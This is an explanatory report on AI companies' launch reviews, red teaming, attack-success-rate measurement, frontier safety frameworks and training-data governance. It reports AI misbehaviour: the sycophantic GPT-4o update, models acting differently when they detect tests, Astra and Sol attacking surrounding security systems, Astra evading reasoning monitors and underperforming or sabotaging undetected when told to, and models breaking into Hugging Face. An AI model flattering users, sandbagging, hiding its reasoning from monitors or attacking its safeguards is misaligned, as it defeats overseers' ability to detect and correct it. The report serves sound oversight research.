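Microsoft reported nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for the year to June 2026, or about ten per working day, and more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, or about nine a week. The Sensitive Uses team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the latest year.

Whether this is a heavy load depends on staffing, which Microsoft doesn't disclose. A team of fifty could give each generative AI case a week of one reviewer's time, while a team of five could give it only half a day. It is also unclear whether 2,500 reviews took place, because Microsoft describes the figure in one passage as cases that teams "submitted" for guidance and elsewhere as reviews it conducted or releases it assessed. A submitted case might still be awaiting review, or the team might have withdrawn it.

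None of the three companies appears to publish how many launches its reviewers refused or changed. Microsoft could presumably count these outcomes, since its records are detailed enough for it to report that nearly 30% of Sensitive Use cases were custom systems for particular customers, and that nearly 21% of those were for healthcare and life sciences.

A low number of refusals wouldn't prove that the reviews were weak. Teams may drop a bad idea before submitting it, or fix a product because they know a review is coming. It would be more useful to know how many launches reviewers delayed, limited or approved with conditions, and how often an executive overruled them. Those figures would still miss any product that never reached review.

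### Launch reviews at Google and OpenAI

Google asks its reviewers to judge whether a product's safeguards adequately reduce its risks. It says that Gemini 3, released in late 2025, went through more safety evaluations than any of its earlier models. The tests showed greater resistance to prompt injection, better protection against cyber misuse and less sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. Google also expands its products to new languages and regions in phases, leaving time for safety work on each, and has stricter protocols for users under 18.

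This describes the contents of a review reasonably well but not its results. Unlike Microsoft, Google doesn't appear to publish how many products it reviews.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a general method for ranking risks by likelihood and impact. OpenAI then accepts a risk, reduces it, or treats it as unacceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, OpenAI redesigns the system, escalates the problem or avoids the risk.

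OpenAI gave its most detailed description of an ordinary launch when it apologised for one that went wrong. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI first ran automated tests on a new version of a ChatGPT model, covering skills such as maths, coding and conversation. Experienced staff then chatted with it to see whether anything seemed off, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety tests covered malicious requests and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users (an A/B test). It added red teaming and tests for severe risks only for potentially frontier models or risky new kinds of product.

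The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while OpenAI used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. A model could therefore score badly for misleading ordinary users without that score blocking its release.

### Red teams, automated tests and outside testers

A red teamer attacking the blood-test reader might hide instructions in a photograph, then revise the attack and try again if it fails. In an automated evaluation, software sends the model a large set of prompts and grades its answers. Red teaming is better at finding unexpected problems, while automated evaluation is better at estimating how common a known problem is and checking whether it has come back.

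Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 1.5 times as many as the year before. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in the same year. These counts don't show which company tested more thoroughly, because neither says how much work an "operation" or an "exercise" involves.

Red teaming and automated testing work best together. RAMPART, a tool that Microsoft released in May 2026, turns a red team's discovery into an automated test that can run each time developers change the software. Google takes a similar approach with Chrome's browsing agent, where security researchers write a varied set of attacks and language models then produce more.

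All three companies also use outside testers. Over the past year Microsoft worked with ten firms that do general red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It is also building a network of testers with 18 universities. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among others. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI had more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, test unfinished versions over several months.

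Outside testers can supply languages and technical skills that a company lacks, and they have less reason to want the product to pass. But the company generally chooses them and controls their access. By all three companies' accounts, the testers report findings and the company makes the launch decision.

Artificial tests may also be a poor guide to how a model treats real users, and hiring more testers won't fix this. Microsoft researchers found that reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test. The models were more likely to comply with harmful requests that the prompt presented as hypothetical or free of consequences.

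### Why attack success rates mislead

Teams often summarise red teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. Reviewers might use these rates to compare two models, or one model before and after a fix. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are unsound. All six authors work at Microsoft or its research division.

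Their first condition, conceptual coherence, is that both rates must measure the same thing. The number of attempts per request can greatly change the reported rate. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each request 2% of the time. A tester who tries each request once will report a success rate of about 2%. If she tries each request 50 times and counts any harmful answer as a success, she will report about 64%. A team that tested last year's model the second way and this year's the first way would appear to have made progress even if both models were equally likely to give harmful answers.

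Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in published research. One study of Meta's Llama 2 reported that a new jailbreak succeeded 89% of the time and an older one only 31%. But with the new method, the researchers collected 392 answers to each request, across 49 model settings, and selected the most harmful-looking one. With the old method, they collected a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

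They then tested the effect themselves. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, so the settings had mattered much less than the repetition. In another experiment, they gave a Llama 2 model each harmful request 50 times, without any jailbreak but with the randomness of its answers turned up, and got a success rate of 83%. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, although the two studies used different graders.

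The second condition is measurement validity, which means that a test must measure what it is meant to measure. Some supposedly harmful prompts aren't harmful. One set of 160 prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answered it helpfully would get a worse safety score. Of the ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were fine.

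The grader can also be wrong in different ways for different models. If *a* is the true success rate, the reported rate will on average be

reported rate = (share of real successes the grader catches) × *a* + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − *a*).

The table works through their example, in which two models are equally safe and the grader is equally accurate on both.

| | Model A | Model B |
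| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that really succeed | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the grader catches | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Grader's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks considerably less safe only because the grader makes different errors on the two models. It catches more of the real successes against Model B and raises more false alarms about it, and each difference accounts for 7 points of the 14-point gap. In a similar real case, researchers testing Claude 2.1 noticed that their graders often misclassified one of its safe responses as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

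Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. It doesn't apply to red teaming that only looks for examples, because a single picture that gets past a child-safety filter is worth knowing about whatever the overall rate. Their evidence also comes from published studies of mostly older models and doesn't show how often companies make this mistake in their own release reviews, though Microsoft says the weaknesses affect commonly used metrics. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), by other researchers, examines how choices about attempts and scoring change the conclusions people draw from a single benchmark.

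### Checking the AI graders

Companies use AI graders because people can't read every answer. To check a grader, companies usually have several people rate the same answers, combine those ratings into one "correct" rating, and see how often the grader's rating matches it.

This method assumes that a correct rating exists, but Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that often there isn't one. Suppose raters have to say whether a rude joke between friends is toxic. Many may think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, but they must pick one. If people tend to choose "no" when unsure and the grader tends to choose "yes", they will seem to disagree even though both judged the joke ambiguous. A worse grader that also tends to choose "no" when unsure will score higher.

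Guerdan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft choose an AI grader by considering every answer a rater finds reasonable, which the usual method does not do. When five commercial language models graded the toxicity of text, the usual method picked a grader that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers' method picked.

That figure comes from one vague kind of judgement. The problem should be much smaller for a specific question, such as whether a chatbot gave out a customer's address. But many questions in release reviews are vaguer, such as whether an answer is harmful, misleading or too flattering. Adding a "maybe" option to the form, and telling raters when to use it, would be a simple improvement.

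### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had combined several changes that looked good separately. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

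The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it on the strength of these results, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The release process included no test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

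The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not the model is good for people. The expert testers were less exposed to this problem because they judged the model against OpenAI's intentions for it.

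OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". Two days after the release it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

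OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this candid account, which reveals more about its release decisions than its general descriptions do. The checks had produced a warning, so the failure lay mostly in how the company weighed it, which the promised changes address directly. Those changes will have worked if OpenAI holds back a popular model because a few testers dislike it, though the public may never hear about such a decision.

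### Meta's chatbot guidelines

A review can also go wrong because the rules it applies are bad. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (August 2025) revealed the contents of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products.

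Meta's rules for its chatbots allowed them to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and write false information as long as they labelled it untrue. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist, according to a Reuters story that Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

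Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta hadn't revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version. It didn't comment on the passage about race.

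The passages about children seem unlikely to have been a simple mistake. The document also prohibited some more explicit descriptions of children under 13, so somebody had apparently thought about where to draw the line, and several departments then approved the document.

On paper, this was a fairly mature practice, with detailed written rules and senior approval. Better testing wouldn't have solved the problem, and might even have hidden it, because a contractor grading the chatbot against these rules would have passed a romantic reply to a child.

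Outsiders can catch such errors only if they can read the rules. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its rules for model behaviour, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reported that the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore can't have affected the launches described here, but critics have a chance to find its mistakes before Microsoft trains any model on it.

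### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, people at Meta reviewed almost every new feature of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and public debate. NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*).

Previously, Meta couldn't release an update to its billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. According to internal documents that NPR obtained, a product team would instead fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. Human reviewers would still see some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

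Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents said Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, not all of which are low-risk. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" by NPR. Meta said the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews, according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists.

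Michel Protti, who runs the programme, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. AI now completes much of the paperwork, finds the relevant legal requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Meta wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default".

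That goal fits NPR's report rather well. The remaining disagreement is about how often a person checks the result. Protti says in most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy. If the experts check every case, people are still reviewing each launch, with better tools. If they check only a sample, most launches now go ahead without a human reviewer, as NPR reported.

Automating the forms is an improvement. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy director, told NPR that Meta would need more AI to move quickly and maintain quality, though people should still check its output. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, was more worried about asking product teams to assess themselves. He said that most engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He had seen earlier self-assessments turn into box-ticking that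 missed significant risks.

Microsoft's questionnaire is similar to the one NPR described, since software at both companies turns a team's answers into a list of requirements. The main difference is that Microsoft's assessment teams join the product team in checking that it has dealt with the risks, while under Meta's plan the product team would usually confirm this alone. Meta's audits should show how often serious problems get through under that arrangement, but Protti gives no error rate.

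## Company rules for models that could cause severe harm, and the laws behind them

Developers review finished products before release, but for capabilities that could kill large numbers of people or cripple vital systems, they also write rules in advance, so that they decide what to do before a valuable model is waiting for approval. The first of these sets of rules, known as frontier safety frameworks, appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by the time METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared them.

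Most frameworks follow the same steps. The company chooses a risk, such as large cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make the harm much more likely, such as breaking into well-defended systems without human help. The company tests its models against the threshold, and any model that reaches it needs particular safeguards. Someone then decides whether those safeguards are good enough.

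### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks a risk under its Preparedness Framework only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from AI to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify, each with two thresholds.

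| Area | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
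| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Before release, automated tests give a rough idea of whether a model is near a threshold. OpenAI decides in advance what score counts as a warning. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available tools, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals and would also use good tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later get more out of the model. If the automated tests aren't enough, OpenAI can add expert red teaming or laboratory studies.

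The results and a report on the planned safeguards go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The report must cover both misuse by people and harm the model causes on its own. For misuse, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitors will catch an attacker in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws could go to hospital security teams before the general public.

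A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level it also needs them during development, because a model that can break into almost anything is dangerous even inside the company. But the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework specifies no safeguards for Critical models. In all three areas, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified them. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

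The requirement for High models is also rather vague. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework gives no figure for how much may remain. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than the 2023 one but "underspecified", because its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. Under the old version, OpenAI would not release a model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). That rule was simpler but would have been very hard to keep as models improved.

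The 2025 version also stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI argued that the risk didn't fit its criteria and needed a response from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi accepted that society had to respond but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

Models soon reached the High level. In capture-the-flag contests, a common test of hacking skill, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. The company began planning as though every new model might be High. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. When it released GPT-5.6, it rated all three versions High for both cybersecurity and biology, but not Critical, because they couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves.

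### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, which despite the name are closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. In the September 2025 version, they cover biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up or automates AI research. Google also sets a lower alert threshold for its tests, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, but Google judged that it had not reached the Critical Capability Level. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google writes an argument that its safeguards are adequate and reviews that argument before general release.

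Under its Frontier Governance Framework (a name OpenAI later used for its own document), Microsoft tracks risks from weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and grades each as low, medium, high or critical. It starts with benchmark tests that need fairly few resources and looks more closely at models that do well on them. A model may launch only if its risk is medium or lower once safeguards are in place. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough.

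Google's framework differs most from the other two in how it handles the highest levels of risk. OpenAI and Microsoft both promise to stop work in some circumstances, while Google's 2025 version focuses on conditions for release and on protecting models from theft.

Anthropic made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused and careless ones carried on. The current policy relies more on published safety goals and regular reports about the risks of its models. Outsiders get more information this way, but they no longer know what would make Anthropic stop training.

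### From promises to duties

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. Before this law, a company that broke its own framework mainly risked damage to its reputation.

The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and explain how it will test for them, then requires the company to do what it wrote. This duty makes companies' promises more believable, but it also gives their lawyers a good reason to advise promising less.

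The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused.

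The Code's safety chapter sets stricter requirements for a framework's contents than California's law does. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. METR (2025) interprets the chapter as requiring companies to describe how they will carry out each stage of risk assessment and mitigation. Signatories also commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, so in principle the duty becomes stricter as the industry's best practice improves. But a regulator would first have to decide what that best practice is.

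### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 for the California and EU rules. It is the company's official framework for California, but only the public summary of a fuller framework for the EU. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also remains in force as company policy.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
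| Risks | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | The Code's four risks, with self-improvement under loss of control |
| Internal use | Covers major internal agents, and Critical models during development | Covers some internal use, where a model might get round human oversight |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it considers it warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
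| Highest level | Halt development until safeguards exist on paper | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable, but no explicit halt |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down" because it has no provision for a halt, uses weaker language on outside testing and covers internal models more narrowly. California can't enforce the older document, and the critics doubt that OpenAI is committed to anything that appears only there.

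OpenAI explains the difference by purpose, since it wrote the newer document only to cover specific legal obligations.

The critics are right that the newer document drops the requirement to halt development. Its highest tiers for cyber and biological risk repeat the Critical thresholds almost word for word, but without the halt. OpenAI could keep developing a model that reached the top cyber tier without breaking the legal document, provided it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

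Their point about outside testing is weaker. The older document says OpenAI "will" have outside tests done, but only if OpenAI thinks they are needed, so neither version guarantees one. The newer document is also stricter in some respects. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, and it covers manipulation again, about a year after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The EU's list is probably the reason, which suggests that the law can widen a framework as well as narrow it.

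OpenAI's explanation is believable, since few companies would volunteer to be fined for breaking promises that no law requires. But it also confirms the critics' main concern, that OpenAI can change or ignore its strongest commitment about its most dangerous models without breaching the document California enforces.

### What the companies call unfinished

OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as "exploratory". It names the risk but sets no level at which a model would need extra safeguards. OpenAI prefers to monitor for manipulation after release, which seems reasonable for a campaign that uses thousands of fake accounts, because OpenAI could spot them from their activity. Monitoring would work less well for a model that is very good at changing one person's mind in a private conversation.

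OpenAI has defined tiers for loss of control, but it calls them exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement. At the middle tier, a model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. At the top tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. It is hard to test whether a model fits these descriptions, because a model that can hide its abilities may hide them during the test.

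OpenAI's work on nuclear weapons risks is incomplete because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, which keeps the company from fully studying those risks by itself. Google likewise described its approach to models that might undermine human control as exploratory in its 2025 framework.

The companies deserve some credit for labelling these parts honestly. But the risks with the least developed rules include those that come from the model's own behaviour, and by the summer of 2026 those risks were no longer hypothetical.

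### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an unreleased model called Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Although the tests were preliminary, the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted internet access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

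Axios reported that OpenAI had told the US government it would delay the release, and that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

On 18 August, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many Astra tasks that had not yet moved to more secure systems. OpenAI also said it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework and would revise it.

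Mia Glaese, who leads research and safety at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Ten days later OpenAI restarted the large run, saying the new safety and security requirements were in place, but some smaller experiments remained on hold.

OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the previous model, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.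 In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. When attackers used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. Requests that Astra didn't refuse would still have to get past separate classifiers and account monitoring. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did.

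The trap result is encouraging, but the test setting was narrow. Six days after release, OpenAI added a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), cautioning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. A limited set of organisations got access that day, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defenders planned later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* noted that these limits also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

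### How much the rule changed

The framework probably does not explain the whole slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety, and that the framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. But OpenAI's wording suggests that the two-week training pause was over by 18 August. If so, it began by 4 August, before the finding about Astra. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in probably caused that pause, or at least started it.

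The threshold had a clearer effect on how OpenAI handled Astra itself. OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra and other cyber work because it had determined that Astra might be Critical, and it extended its monitoring on the day it announced this finding. It also limited who could use the model's most dangerous skills. These steps took time and computing power.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the rule exactly. The framework requires it to "halt further development", yet some work on Astra continued throughout August under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that the halt applies only until it has specified suitable safeguards, and that it specified them at once. The framework doesn't say how detailed the specification must be, who has to approve it or whether a blog post is enough.

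Not For Private Gain's more serious objection is that OpenAI improvised the safeguards when it needed them. The point of writing rules early is to set them before anyone has a finished model to sell. By August, OpenAI was setting the standard for a model it was eager to release, and outsiders had no earlier one to compare it with.

OpenAI had been planning for High models since December 2025 and released one in February, six months before the Astra finding. With that much warning, it could have published a provisional standard then and corrected it later. There was some reason to wait, because a company can't easily design protection against abilities it has never seen. OpenAI learned a lot from the Hugging Face break-in that it could not have known in 2025, and a detailed standard from that year might have required the wrong things.

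One of Astra's test results shows why an earlier standard would have been useful. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

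OpenAI considers this acceptable for now, because Astra did so only when instructed and broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. OpenAI may well be right, but the finding is uncomfortably close to the middle tier for loss of control, in which a model can "reliably" avoid detection. OpenAI has marked that tier as exploratory. A standard written before Astra existed could have set a limit on how much visibility could be lost.

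### The promised revision

OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. On 28 September, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would become a "safety case", a full evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

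OpenAI's *Safety* news page for the following weeks lists updated rules for model behaviour but no new framework. In mid-November, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the old risk areas and the High and Critical levels. A day later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research through to release and could supply much of the missing text.

The April 2025 rule applies to Astra and any other Critical model until OpenAI adopts a revision. Under that rule, OpenAI must halt their development unless the controls it introduced in August count as the missing standard. The company evidently thinks they do, since it released Astra under the framework.

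## How training data is sourced, documented and controlled

Frontier safety frameworks mostly concern what a model can do once it is trained. By then the developer has already chosen the training data, and a bad choice is hard to undo. Data governance is a company's control over where its data comes from, what the data may be used for, who can use it, and how it is documented and deleted.

Suppose the company behind the blood-test reader wants to train a better model. It plans to copy posts from health forums where people discuss their results, and to buy photographs of lab reports from a data broker.

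### Collection and rights

Software does nearly all the copying of training data. For its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages and cut them to 794 billion by removing adult sites, piracy sites and other unwanted material, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). Looking at each remaining page for one second would take a person about 25,000 years.

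The first rights check is automatic too. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should skip, and Microsoft (2026) says its crawler obeys these files. Microsoft also excludes sites on the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets.

Both checks work on whole sites, which is their main weakness. A health forum might block crawlers while one of its members reposts the same discussion on an open blog. A forum that allows crawlers might contain a chapter copied from a medical textbook. A piracy site that isn't on the list also gets through unless another filter catches it.

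Bought data needs more human judgement. Microsoft checks the accuracy, ownership and permitted uses of datasets from other companies. If a developer bought photographs of lab reports from a broker, someone would have to read the contract and find out whether the patients had agreed to their use in training, because the photographs don't show this.

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors, shows how expensive a failure in data sourcing can be. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online collections such as Library Genesis. It later bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. That September Anthropic agreed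 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files.

A pirated novel contains the same words as a purchased one, so developers can't identify pirated copies by filtering the text alone. They need a record of where each file came from. Records wouldn't have been enough at Anthropic, where the staff who downloaded the pirated books knew the source. Someone also needed to have the authority to refuse the download and to exercise it.

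### Tracing licences by hand

Public datasets may be listed with the wrong licence or none at all. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts, published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, most of them for fine-tuning models. Its members searched papers, code repositories and websites by hand for each dataset's creators and original terms. They found that popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licences listed were wrong.

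A common cause is that people combine and repackage datasets. Someone might release forum posts for research only, someone else might add them to a larger collection, and a third person might upload the collection under a licence that allows commercial use. The group published its corrected records with a tool that filters datasets by licence, so developers don't have to repeat the search. In 2024 it extended the audit to speech and video, covering nearly 4,000 datasets in all.

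The audit is good evidence that tracing rights took a lot of manual work in 2023, but weaker evidence about large developers, because it covered public datasets and not the companies' own procedures. Microsoft says it used no open-source training datasets for MAI-Thinking-1's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. That avoids the mislabelled licences, but Microsoft still has to judge its rights to web pages, which often have no licence.

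Microsoft's marketing promised "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data", but The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* pointed out that the company's technical report describes a mixture of licensed and publicly available material. Some of it came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Willison wrote that the model has the same licensing problems as its major competitors. Using unlicensed pages may well be legal in the US, but it doesn't match Microsoft's description of the data as commercially licensed.

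### Filtering and duplicates

Next, software extracts the text from each page, scores its quality and removes duplicates. To find near-duplicates, it breaks each page into short sequences of words and estimates

similarity = sequences the two pages share ÷ distinct sequences in both pages together.

Microsoft treats pages as duplicates when their similarity score reaches 0.8. Two copies of a forum post with different menus would probably meet that threshold, but a paraphrase probably wouldn't. Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to memorise a passage, which helps with privacy and copyright.

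AI does much of the sorting. Microsoft uses classifiers to label pages by topic and educational value, and language models to judge the quality of some technical material. When a language model cleans up a page, it can only keep or delete existing text, so it can't add made-up content.

Engineers still write special extraction code for valuable websites that general tools handle badly. Microsoft's staff also inspected websites by hand and excluded those with large amounts of AI-generated text.

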